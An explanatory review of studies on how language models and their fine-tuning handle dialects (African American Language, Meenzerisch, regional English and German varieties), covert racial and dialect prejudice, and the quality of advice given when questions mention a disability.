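Rater choices only partly shape a reward model. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score possible one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and to 53 variations on it, then ranked the scores. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, or individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about communion, or relationships, such as "love". The base models showed the same difference.

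To test whether preference data could remove the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They varied the number of comparisons from about 13,000 to 106,000. The gap narrowed with more data and disappeared at roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a run with 77,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped changing about a third of the way through.

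When the researchers used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the resulting reward model still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones even after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's writing ability, which may have preserved its values too.

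These experiments measured agency and communion, not dialect, so 100,000 is not an estimate of what AAL would need. Well-chosen dialect examples might work much faster, but ordinary preference data contain few of them. The closest thing to a count comes from *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran dialect detectors on the preference data for two open models and flagged 0.81% of prompts for OLMo 2 and 0.64% for Tülu 3. The detectors tend to give false alarms on users' requests, so the true shares are probably lower. At 0.81%, 100,000 comparisons would include about 800 with any dialect.

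### From the scores to the finished model

A reward model's bias doesn't always carry over to the assistant it helps train. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model for Starling, an open chat model, on 554 questions from Reddit about countries, such as which has the best flag. The reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries, and its rankings closely matched those of American adults in Gallup polls. But Starling ranked countries much as its base model had. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts seldom raised the subject, so the reward model's scores had little chance to influence Starling.

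The same reasoning applies to dialect. If hardly any training prompts contain AAL, a reward model's mistakes about AAL will do limited direct damage.

Ryan and colleagues also measured how well models understood three varieties of English before and after fine-tuning. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. The researchers gave each model a transcript that stopped just before the correct guess and asked it to name the word.

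The base models did badly on all three varieties of English. Llama 2 was about 5% accurate and Mistral about 8%, and accuracy differed by only about one point between varieties. Fine-tuning widened that gap to as much as 17.1 points, because accuracy rose most on American English. The table shows Mistral's gains, in percentage points, from training on two sets of example answers.

| Fine-tuned version of Mistral | American | Nigerian | Indian |
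|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

These gains came before preference training, which had much smaller effects. When developers turned Mistral SFT into the chat model Zephyr, preference training significantly improved accuracy on American English. When they turned OpenChat into Starling, none of the changes was statistically significant. Fine-tuning as a whole widened the gap, but most of the widening came from training the models to imitate example answers.

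Fine-tuning may also have revealed a gap that already existed. Two models that almost never solve a puzzle will get similar scores, whatever else they know. A base model might have understood American English much better and still failed because it did not grasp the task. The transcripts also came from different games for each group, so the hints could differ in difficulty as well as dialect.

The effects on other languages were more encouraging. Tülu 2's developers meant to train it in English, but 13.1% of its example answers were in other languages. Fine-tuning improved its reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, including English, and its question answering in six. Zephyr's example answers were 99.9% English, and it became significantly worse at question answering in six of the nine.

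All four chat models became 0.8% to 12.7% worse at answering questions in Bengali. Only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples in Tülu 2's data were in Bengali. This fits the idea that fine-tuning helps the languages it covers, but the study compared released models and did not vary the data.

Fine-tuning also shifted the opinions in the models' answers. On 245 survey questions, all the models' answers agreed more with Nigerians' than with Americans' before fine-tuning, and more with Americans' afterwards. Agreement with Americans also rose relative to agreement with people in China and Jordan, but not relative to agreement with people in Germany or Australia.

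Kou and colleagues' newer study separates the stages more carefully. They used ten open model families whose developers released a version after each stage of fine-tuning. They gave the models matching requests in several varieties of English and checked whether the replies picked up features of the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies differed between varieties as much as the requests did, and 0 means they did not differ at all.

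In one OLMo 2 model, the score for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.12 after training on example answers and 0.06 after preference training. The score for AAL started at 0.02 and fell to almost zero. The model could still produce AAL features when asked to use the dialect, at 57% of their rate in real AAL text. Models also differ in how strongly they default to mainstream English. In a multiple-choice test in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Google's Gemma 3 chose an AAL continuation of AAL text 63.4% of the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the mainstream one 59.9% of the time.

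All ten families used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Kou and colleagues took two versions of the same reply, one matching the user's variety of English, and measured how DPO changed the probability of each, adjusting for how likely each had been beforehand. In all ten families, DPO was more favourable to replies that matched British and Australian spelling than to replies that matched AAL and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

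The difference was small, averaging 0.020 nats per token, or about 2% in probability. The researchers chose this analysis after the study had begun, and their planned analysis found a clear effect in only two of the ten families. Spelling "colour" with a "u" is a different kind of change from altering a verb, so the result may not reflect the social standing of the varieties. The base models already followed the same order, which suggests that preference training maintained it rather than creating it.

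In a further experiment, Kou and colleagues added comparisons in which the preferred reply was in AAL or Singlish. The model matched dialect features that were absent from the new examples only when they added 60,000 comparisons, a third of all the training data. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 was not enough. This is better evidence than the audit of released models because the researchers changed the data themselves, but they tested only how the model replied, not whether it understood users any better.

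### When "black" stops meaning race

Fine-tuning can also change which meaning a model gives to an ordinary word. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had fine-tuned to be helpful and safe, often called alignment. It used 9,232 prompts based on psychological tests of racial stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the same kinds of words.

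Alignment cut the share of answers that endorsed the stereotype (explicit bias) from 49.6% to 8.1%. But the share of pairings that linked "black" to the negative word (implicit bias) rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, while an unbiased model would score about 50%. A developer who used only the explicit prompts would have recorded a large improvement. The comparison covers all of Meta's fine-tuning, so it can't show how much preference training contributed.

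To look for a cause, Sun and colleagues turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a new prompt, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, the copied activity shifted the answer towards colour almost exactly as much as activity from prompts plainly about colour did. In the base model, it favoured neither meaning by much. Names such as DeShawn and Jake still pushed the aligned model strongly towards race, so it had not lost the concept of race.

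Sun and colleagues propose that alignment teaches a model to suppress bias when it represents race, and that this safeguard stays inactive when the model reads "black" as a colour. To test this, they restored the racial meaning by replacing the model's activity for "black" and "white" with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

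They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms. Changing only the first 20 of its 32 layers reduced implicit bias to 42.3%, slightly past the neutral point, while changing only the last 12 reduced it to 58.7%. The early-layer version also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, but it failed to give a direct answer in 3.7% of cases, up from 0.7%.

The starting figure of 61.1% fits poorly with the proposed explanation, because the aligned 8B model gave mostly biased answers to explicit prompts even though it represented race and colour about equally. Its safeguard must have been much weaker than the one in the 70B model, whose behaviour the researchers set out to explain. The 431 examples also discussed matters such as unequal treatment at work, so they may have taught the model to be cautious about race in general, as well as changing how it read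 the two words. Replacing the internal activity avoids that problem, and it had a smaller effect.

This bias is only partly an omission that fine-tuning created. The base model already paired "black" with negative words more often than chance, so that association probably came from the pretraining text. The aligned model lacked the racial reading of an ambiguous word. A small amount of relevant text restored that reading and reduced the bias, as the working test for omission requires. But Sun and colleagues did not examine Meta's fine-tuning data. The data may have contained too few ambiguous examples, or the training may have discouraged the model from bringing up race.

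### What word associations can show

People rarely ask a chatbot to pair "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". The task forces a choice without giving any reason for it, so even a faint association can decide the answer. Sun and colleagues also set the models to always give their most likely response, so a model that leans 51% to 49% towards one pairing will choose it on every attempt. A score of 91.4% therefore shows a lean that was consistent across prompts but not necessarily strong.

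The association may not be about people. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the aligned 70B model scored 93.6%, almost the same as when it didn't. Colour alone could explain the link, since many revolvers are black and English has plenty of phrases like "black mark". When the test used names typical of Black and white Americans instead, the score fell to 38.5%, meaning the model linked the negative words more often to the white-sounding names.

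Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever produced it. This standard makes sense for public text, since readers can't inspect the model's internal activity. But it is a poor guide to how the model would treat a Black patient or job applicant, whose name or background would usually make race much clearer than the word "black" does in a list. Paired tests in which the model makes a decision about a person would be better evidence of how it treats people.

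## Dialects: what models get wrong, and how this differs from prejudice

A model can misunderstand a dialect speaker, and it can also rate the speaker as less intelligent or less employable because of how they write. These problems may need different remedies. Training on more dialect text should reduce misunderstanding, but a model could understand every word and still give the speaker a lower rating.

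### Unknown words

The German city of Mainz has its own dialect, Meenzerisch. National television broadcasts carnival speeches in it once a year, but it has fewer and fewer native speakers. In Meenzerisch, "Schimmes" means "hunger", and "Schlobb" means "bow" or "knot". An "Aaweiderworschd" is a pickled cucumber, although the last part of the word means "sausage".

In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) digitised a 1966 dictionary of Meenzerisch, the dialect of Mainz, and used it to test 12 open-weight models. They gave each model a word, said it came from the dialect, and asked for a definition in Standard German. Another model judged whether the answer matched any of the dictionary's definitions. On average, the models defined 4.24% of 1,851 dialect words correctly, compared with 86.89% of a sample of English words.

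When asked for the dialect word that matched a definition, models averaged 0.56% accuracy, compared with 58.77% in English. The test required an exact spelling, which is harsh for a dialect in which even the name of Mainz can be spelled "Meenz" or "Määnz".

Models know English better than any other language, so a comparison with Standard German words would have shown more clearly how much of the gap comes from dialect. Some of the dictionary's words, such as "Schwollescheer" (members of a cavalry troop), may also be obscure in Mainz today, and the researchers did not test how many of the words current speakers know. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 80 points. But the models saw each word on its own, so they might do better with a whole sentence.

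The accuracy of the best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 6.27% to 9.24% when the researchers showed it 50 dictionary entries with similar spellings. It rose to 8.37% when they instead gave the model a list of spelling and sound rules that another model had extracted from sample entries. Such rules can help a model connect "Meenz" with "Mainz", but it has to learn that "Schimmes" means hunger from text that uses or explains the word.

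General German text does not seem to be a good substitute for dialect text. One of the 12 models, Leo-HessianAI 70B, had extra pretraining in German, and it defined only 4.81% of the words. But it was built on the older Llama 2, so the comparison is loose.

### Misread grammar

Dialects can also use familiar words with unfamiliar grammar, as in "She BEEN married". In Standard German, "mir" means "me" or "to me". In Meenzerisch it can also mean "we", which, according to Bui and colleagues, confuses children from Mainz when they start school. A model that has learned only the standard meaning could mistake the person doing something for the person it is done to.

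African American Language (AAL) has an unchanging "be" that marks recurring actions or states. A patient who writes "my chest be hurting" means that the pain keeps coming back, though they may feel fine when writing. A model that reads "be" as "is" could respond as if the pain were a single episode.

That example is hypothetical. The best-documented misreadings of AAL grammar are still those by human court reporters and police transcribers.

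### Unrecognised varieties

Some words mean different things in different varieties of a language. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a shopping assistant to buy red pants. An American user wants trousers, but a British user wants underwear. A single request may not show which the user means, but a longer conversation often contains clues.

Oh and colleagues tested whether models could use such clues to recognise American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. They had language models write conversations in American English and convert them to the other varieties, using lists of differences that native speakers had checked. The models being tested then had to name the variety or choose the reply that suited it.

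The best models averaged about 70% on each task, and none reached 40% on Canadian English. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 identified 33% of the Canadian conversations correctly and labeled 31% American. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B identified 15% correctly and labeled 69% American. Models also tended to label Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British.

The 17 models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, plus open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek families. All are now more than a year old, so the results don't show how well today's leading models would do.

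Oh and colleagues suggest that failing to recognise a variety leads to later mistakes. This is plausible for "pants", but they did not check whether the models that mislabelled a conversation also misinterpreted it, and a model can interpret "colour" correctly without identifying whether the writer is British or Canadian.

A model can also recognise a dialect without understanding it. The models in the Mainz study failed even though the dialect had been identified. Yang found something similar with AAL after training a simple classifier on the internal activity of nine models as they answered problems. For every model, the classifier could tell AAL from mainstream English at least 99% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore encoded the difference in some form, although this doesn't prove that the models used it.

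### Weaker reasoning

Dialect can lower a model's accuracy even when the task has nothing to do with language, as in Yang's reasoning problems. On those involving school mathematics, dialect lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 88.3% to 77.0%, but that of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 only from 94.0% to 92.0%.

### Caricatured replies

A model that recognises a dialect may imitate it badly. Oh and colleagues describe an earlier system that was designed to convert text into different varieties, rather than a chatbot replying spontaneously. It turned a request for advice on a linen closet into supposed Irish English that included "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat". Their Irish reviewers called "thou" archaic.

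*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of chatbots' own replies. That study gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages by native speakers of ten English dialects. The replies to some dialects were worse, partly because the models had trouble understanding the messages.

A model needs to understand many more dialect features than it should use, because people don't necessarily want a chatbot to talk as they do. Oh and colleagues asked linguists which features of their own variety a model should use. For some varieties, the linguists rejected up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database. In a separate comparison covering six varieties, native speakers preferred replies limited to the approved features in 81% of cases, and replies containing everything a user might say in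 only 4%.

### How the matched-guise test works

These failures don't show that a model is prejudiced against the speaker. To test for prejudice, researchers can run a paired test and ask the model what the writer of each version is like. Sociolinguists have long done this with recordings, a method called the matched-guise technique.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique for language models. One of their AAL tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the mainstream version begins "I am so happy". The researchers placed each version in prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

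To measure how strongly a model associates a word with AAL, they compared its probabilities after the two versions:

association with AAL = average over pairs of ln(probability after the AAL version / probability after the mainstream version)

A positive score means the model links the word more with AAL. As an invented example, if the model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAL version and 1% after the mainstream one, that pair would contribute ln 2, or about 0.69.

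Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked with AAL included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three were also among the five that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in surveys published in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the most strongly associated adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant".

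Difficulty reading unfamiliar text could not adequately explain the result. Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes about AAL. They also tested eight features of AAL separately, including the habitual "be" and the missing "is" in "he running", and found that each one evoked the stereotypes.

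The design has two limitations. The mainstream versions also tidy up casual spellings such as "cus", so part of the difference may reflect informality, although the tests of single features reduce this concern. The main results combine 2,019 matched pairs with a second set of tweets that differ in subject as well as dialect. The second set is more realistic, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things, but it can't isolate the effect of dialect. Hofmann and colleagues report broadly consistent results from the two sets.

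### Jobs and criminal trials

The researchers also asked the models to make decisions about the writers. When matching people to occupations, the models were most likely to link AAL with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least likely to link it with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. They also associated it with music and comedy. Jobs that the models linked more strongly with AAL tended to have lower prestige, but the strength of the link explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

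In a hypothetical trial, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text the defendant had written or spoken. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in mainstream English. In another experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for AAL and 22.8% for mainstream English.

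The percentages show that dialect can change a model's decision when the model has little other evidence. They are not estimates of what would happen in a real courtroom, because the models were forced to choose without useful evidence and no court should decide a case on the basis of a tweet.

### What human feedback changed

To test whether training on human feedback removes this prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated each model's strongest associations for favourability, from −2 to 2.

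| What the researchers measured | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Associations when asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Associations with text in AAL | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the small change in the second is not. Human feedback seems to have improved the model's answers about race but left its responses to dialect roughly unchanged. The paper's own comparison doesn't support the claim in its discussion that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, because the difference in strength was not significant either (P = 0.3). GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other parts of their training, so this was not a controlled test of human feedback.

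Hofmann and colleagues suggest a reason for the pattern. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of the training text and penalise it in fine-tuning. But common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAL and mainstream English equally.

### Tests on newer models

The newest model in that study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg's study concerns a common use of models, labeling large numbers of texts for researchers, content moderators or recruiters.

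Törnberg wrote 15 personal introductions and 20 messages in both AAL and mainstream English, then asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in AAL.

| Label | Average change, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
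| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −15 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The consequences would depend on how someone used the labels. A recruiter could reject an applicant whose introduction seemed less professional, and a moderator could remove a post because a model wrongly marked it toxic. A researcher could conclude that AAL speakers are angrier than other people when the difference came from the labelling.

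Törnberg argues that calling AAL less professional has no linguistic basis. A model that does so might be predicting how employers would react to AAL, which could be accurate and still unfair to the applicant. That defence is less convincing for judgments of intelligence, since the two versions expressed the same content.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The models gave more than 144,000 responses, but to only 35 pairs of texts. Törnberg also added AAL features systematically from a list, so the texts may contain more of them than people would normally use in an introduction. The drop in "professional tone" varied between models, from 99 points in one to about 15 in another, so a gap of 77 points is not inevitable.

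In a separate experiment, Törnberg left the text unchanged and varied only the person's name. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected a well-known bias that auditors can easily test for. An employer who tested a model only for name bias would miss the much larger penalty for dialect.

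Kondapally and colleagues examined how models compare two people directly, as they might when ranking job applicants. They used Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 matched pairs and had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4.

All three models generally rated the mainstream versions more favourably, and the gap usually widened when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half on average. When two tweets have the same meaning, a model may focus on their only difference, so the effect might be smaller for real applicants with different experience. But testing a model on one text at a time could underestimate the bias in a ranking system.

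### German dialects

This kind of prejudice also occurs in languages other than English and against dialects not associated with race. Before the Mainz study, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. The researchers paired each of 350 passages from Wikipedia articles written in dialect with a Standard German translation checked by a native speaker.

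The researchers showed a model both versions as the work of two writers, then asked it to make decisions about the writers. In one task, it had to give one writer a job that requires little education, such as farmworker, and the other a job that requires a lot, such as psychiatrist. The researchers scored each decision +1 if the dialect writer got the job requiring less education and −1 if not. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91, so it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time.

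The choice was forced, so even a weak preference could produce a score that high. However, the passages were encyclopedia articles, which gave the models no obvious reason to think the dialect writer was less educated. To check whether the models were just reacting to text that looked wrong, the researchers damaged about half the words in the Standard German passages and repeated a test in which the models assigned adjectives to the two writers. Except when judging friendliness, the models were more biased against dialect than against damaged text.

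Naming a dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. In the decision tasks, the two approaches differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming the dialect produced more bias in 88% of those. Kondapally and colleagues also found that labels increased bias in two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons of tweets.

This is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are less biased when the group is named, though both papers present the two results as contradictory. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, while the later studies named a dialect. Developers have trained models to avoid demeaning African Americans, but may have given little thought to people described as speakers of Bavarian or AAL.

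### Why more dialect text might not remove prejudice

To understand a dialect, a model needs examples that show what its words and grammar mean. Whether the model is prejudiced depends more on what its training text associates with the dialect's speakers. Hofmann and colleagues point to "mock Ebonics", text that imitates AAL to make fun of its speakers. Adding ordinary conversations could teach the model what stressed BEEN means without outweighing the mockery.

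A model that recognises a dialect more reliably may also apply a stereotype more consistently. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAL text better but showed stronger covert prejudice. If prejudice were only a side effect of poor understanding, it should have weakened as prediction improved. The finding doesn't prove that adding AAL text to the training data would fail to reduce prejudice, because larger models may also be better at learning stereotypes from the same corpus.

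The kind of text added to the training data probably matters. More tweets and song lyrics could strengthen the link between AAL and informality. Text in which AAL speakers teach, give medical advice or discuss their work might improve both the model's comprehension of AAL and its associations with the dialect. Researchers could test this by training one small model with such text and another without it, then measuring each model's comprehension and prejudice separately.

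Even training aimed directly at prejudice has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both the dialect and mainstream versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the mainstream one. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the versions' ratings shrank for about half of the 12 traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight.

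### Will larger models solve the problem?

Larger models tend to understand dialects better, but the gains are uneven. In the Mainz study, average accuracy on definitions was 2.5% for models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 4.9% for those with 14 to 32 billion, and 5.3% for those with 70 to 120 billion. Oh and colleagues found that recognition of English varieties also improved with size before levelling off among the largest models. They guessed the sizes of the Claude models, so the exact shape of that trend is uncertain.

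Yang's reasoning tests included a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap between AAL and mainstream English narrowed from the smaller model to the larger one in three families, from 5.7 to 4.4 points in Llama, from 4.2 to 1.6 in Gemma and from 3.4 to 3.1 in GPT-5.5. In Qwen, it widened from 1.5 to 4.4 points. Larger models may therefore make fewer mistakes with a dialect overall but still serve its speakers less well than speakers of mainstream English.

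There is less reason to expect larger models to show less prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found that prejudice against AAL increased with model size, and Bui, Holtermann and colleagues found the same for German dialects. When models made decisions about writers based on samples of their dialect, the larger model in a family was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

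These studies don't cover the largest models now in use, which also differ from older ones in their data and fine-tuning. The trends so far give some reason to expect that newer models will understand dialects better, but no reason to expect that they will be less prejudiced.

### Can users switch to the standard form?

Many people who speak a dialect also write the standard form, and switching to it can help them. Judging by Yang's paired problems, rewriting an AAL problem in its mainstream version would raise GPT-5.5's chance of solving it by about three percentage points. German dialects are mainly spoken, so many of their speakers probably already type to chatbots in something close to Standard German.

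But switching takes knowledge that not everyone has. Speakers of Meenzerisch usually pronounce the German "ch" and "sch" sounds the same and learn the difference at primary school. Oh and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers don't use standard American English. A British user who switched would have to remember to ask for "pants" when they want trousers.

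Some people also don't want to switch. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and Bui, Holtermann and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which dialect speakers wanted language technology that works in their dialects. The survey shows demand, but it doesn't measure how much time or accuracy people lose by switching.

A user also has to notice the error. If a chatbot misreads "She BEEN married" and gives a fluent answer about divorce, the user may just think the advice is bad and not rephrase the question. And people can't switch dialects if they don't know that a model will read their words. Hofmann and colleagues note that some employers already use automated systems to analyse applicants' social media posts, which applicants may have written for friends.

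## Disability: text about disabled people and text by them

Disability is a common subject in training text, unlike dialects such as AAL, which are scarce. Clinicians, charities, relatives, journalists and government offices publish a lot about disabled people and often treat disability as a problem to cure or an obstacle to overcome. Disabled people write online too, but there seems to be no published count of how much of the text about disability they wrote. If outsiders wrote most of it, a model could contain many facts about blindness but lack much of what blind people know.

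Disabled people and outsiders can differ even in basic wording. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred terms like "autistic person" to "person with autism". In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a story about "a talented software engineer with autism", and participants from the autistic community objected to that phrase.

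### Reporting bias

Even accurate text can give a distorted picture, because people rarely write down what they take for granted. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) study this habit, known as reporting bias, in *Introducing MARB*. Most bananas are yellow, for example, but "green banana" tends to be more common in text than "yellow banana".

Writers describe people in the same way. In a 20-billion-word collection of English-language news, mostly from American sources, about 16 in every 1,000 uses of "woman" came with the description "Black" and about 5 with "white", although white women far outnumber Black women in the United States. Writers presumably treated whiteness as the default.

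Writers probably leave out disability in a similar way. A reporter who writes about a baker is likely to mention her wheelchair if the story is about access or illness, and to leave it out if the story is about bread. The baker may also leave it out when she writes about bread. In a model's training data, wheelchairs would then appear mostly alongside hospitals, ramps and triumphs over adversity, and adding more text with the same omissions wouldn't correct this.

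The MARB dataset could test this idea. It contains 28,500 web sentences that mention "a person", "a woman" or "a man", and versions of each that add one of 13 descriptions related to disability, such as "deaf" or "without a disability". Comparing a model's perplexity on these versions shows which descriptions it predicts best. So far, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez have published results only for race, in three older models, and for sexuality and gender identity, in three newer ones. On average, all six models predicted these descriptions better for women than for men. But BERT, one of the older models, predicted "white" about as well as "Black". If it had learned that whiteness usually goes unmentioned because it seems obvious, it should have predicted "white" less well.

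GPT-4o's stories may show the effects of reporting bias about disability. In one, a blind woman named Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the disabled participants who judged this line called it ableist, meaning that it treats typical abilities as superior. People seldom write about a blind person making coffee except as an achievement, so a model may have few other ways to write about it. Smith and colleagues kept generating stories until most of their pilot readers found ableism in them, so the example doesn't show how often models write like this.

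### Advice that mentions a disability

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) tested whether a model's advice gets worse when a question mentions a disability. They used GPT-4o to draft questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and kept 234 after checking them by hand. They then paired every question with nine versions that each named a type of disability, which made 2,106 versions. In one pair, the original question is how to plan for an emergency fund, and the other version adds "as a person with Speech Impairments".

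The researchers asked 21 models all the questions and scored the answers in three ways. Another model rated their quality from 1 to 10, based on relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. A program called VADER measured tone by adding up positive and negative words, and a classifier measured how favourably each answer portrayed people. The table shows how often the disability version scored at least 5% worse than the ordinary one.

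| Type of disability | Lower quality | More negative tone | Less favourable portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 48% | 60% | 56% |
| Neurological | 43% | 55% | 51% |
| Hearing | 42% | 67% | 61% |
| Mobility | 42% | 62% | 63% |
| Genetic and developmental | 41% | 51% | 54% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 37% | 44% | 47% |
| Learning | 37% | 49% | 59% |
| Vision | 37% | 52% | 61% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 36% | 56% | 52% |

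Questions about speech fared worst on quality, questions about hearing on tone, and questions about mobility on portrayal. These percentages are shares of pairs and don't measure how much worse the answers were, although the paper sometimes describes them as if they did.

Many of the figures for tone and portrayal are close to what chance would produce. If mentioning a disability had no effect, random variation would still make the disability version score lower up to half the time. The 67% for hearing is well above that, but the 49% for learning disorders is not. VADER also gives lower scores to answers that frankly describe pain or barriers, even though the user may need such an answer.

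The evidence on quality is stronger. All 21 models gave answers of lower average quality to the disability versions of questions, and the differences were statistically significant. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the published test statistic implies a moderate effect of roughly half a standard deviation. That model's answers averaged about 7.9 out of 10 when the question mentioned vision, 7.6 for hearing and 7.4 for speech. The disability version received the lower-quality answer in 29% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Larger models tended to do better on quality but not on tone or portrayal.

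Models mistakenly recommended screen readers, which read text aloud, to people with hearing impairments, and captions to people with visual impairments. One model invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. As in the overshadowing experiments, a model may respond to the common words, linking "impairment" and "technology" to the best-known tools whatever the impairment is.

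Over-caution learned in fine-tuning can't easily explain such answers, because they are confident and wrong. A small experiment also suggests that the models lacked relevant knowledge or failed to use it. Panda and colleagues gave two models a list of suitable tools for vision, hearing and speech impairments before the models answered. In the published scores, average quality rose in nine of 12 comparisons for speech, where the original answers had been worst, but in only one of 12 for vision. The gains for speech averaged about 0.2 points out of 10. The list could have supplied facts the models had never learned or prompted them to use facts they had.

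Some of the recommendations counted as errors may be good advice. The paper marks text-to-speech software as a poor recommendation for people with speech impairments, but it also lists text-to-speech apps among the tools that suit them. Someone who can't speak clearly may use such an app to talk. Evaluators who think text-to-speech is only for reading to blind people would penalise a correct answer, and a model used as a judge could make the same mistake.

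The paired questions also differ in difficulty. A model asked about emergency funds and speech impairments can recommend the wrong assistive device, a mistake that can't arise when the question is about emergency funds in general. The comparison might be fairer if the ordinary question included an equally specific but unrelated detail, such as the user's job.

Caution may matter more for mental health, where the gaps were among the smallest. Panda and colleagues suggest that training on sensitive subjects makes models less direct about them, and so less likely to make mistakes. They didn't test this by comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

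### Disabilities that general advice leaves out

When a user asks how to make a hospital accessible without naming a disability, the model has to supply the relevant ones. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) put 35 such questions to 17 models and used GPT-4.1 to record which of AccessEval's nine types of disability each answer covered and in how much detail.

The average answer covered between 44% and 64% of the types of disability, depending on the model. Averaged across the models, 84% of answers covered vision, 81% mobility and 74% hearing, but only 43% covered mental health, 26% genetic and developmental conditions, and 24% speech. The level of detail was even more uneven. GPT-4.1 gave several specific suggestions about vision in 34% of its answers, but about speech in only 3% and about mental health in none.

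This ranking fits reporting bias, since ramps, Braille and captions are the examples people usually give when they write about access. But the ranking doesn't predict the quality of advice very well. Speech did badly in both studies, but mobility, one of the most often mentioned disabilities, still had one of the larger quality gaps in AccessEval.

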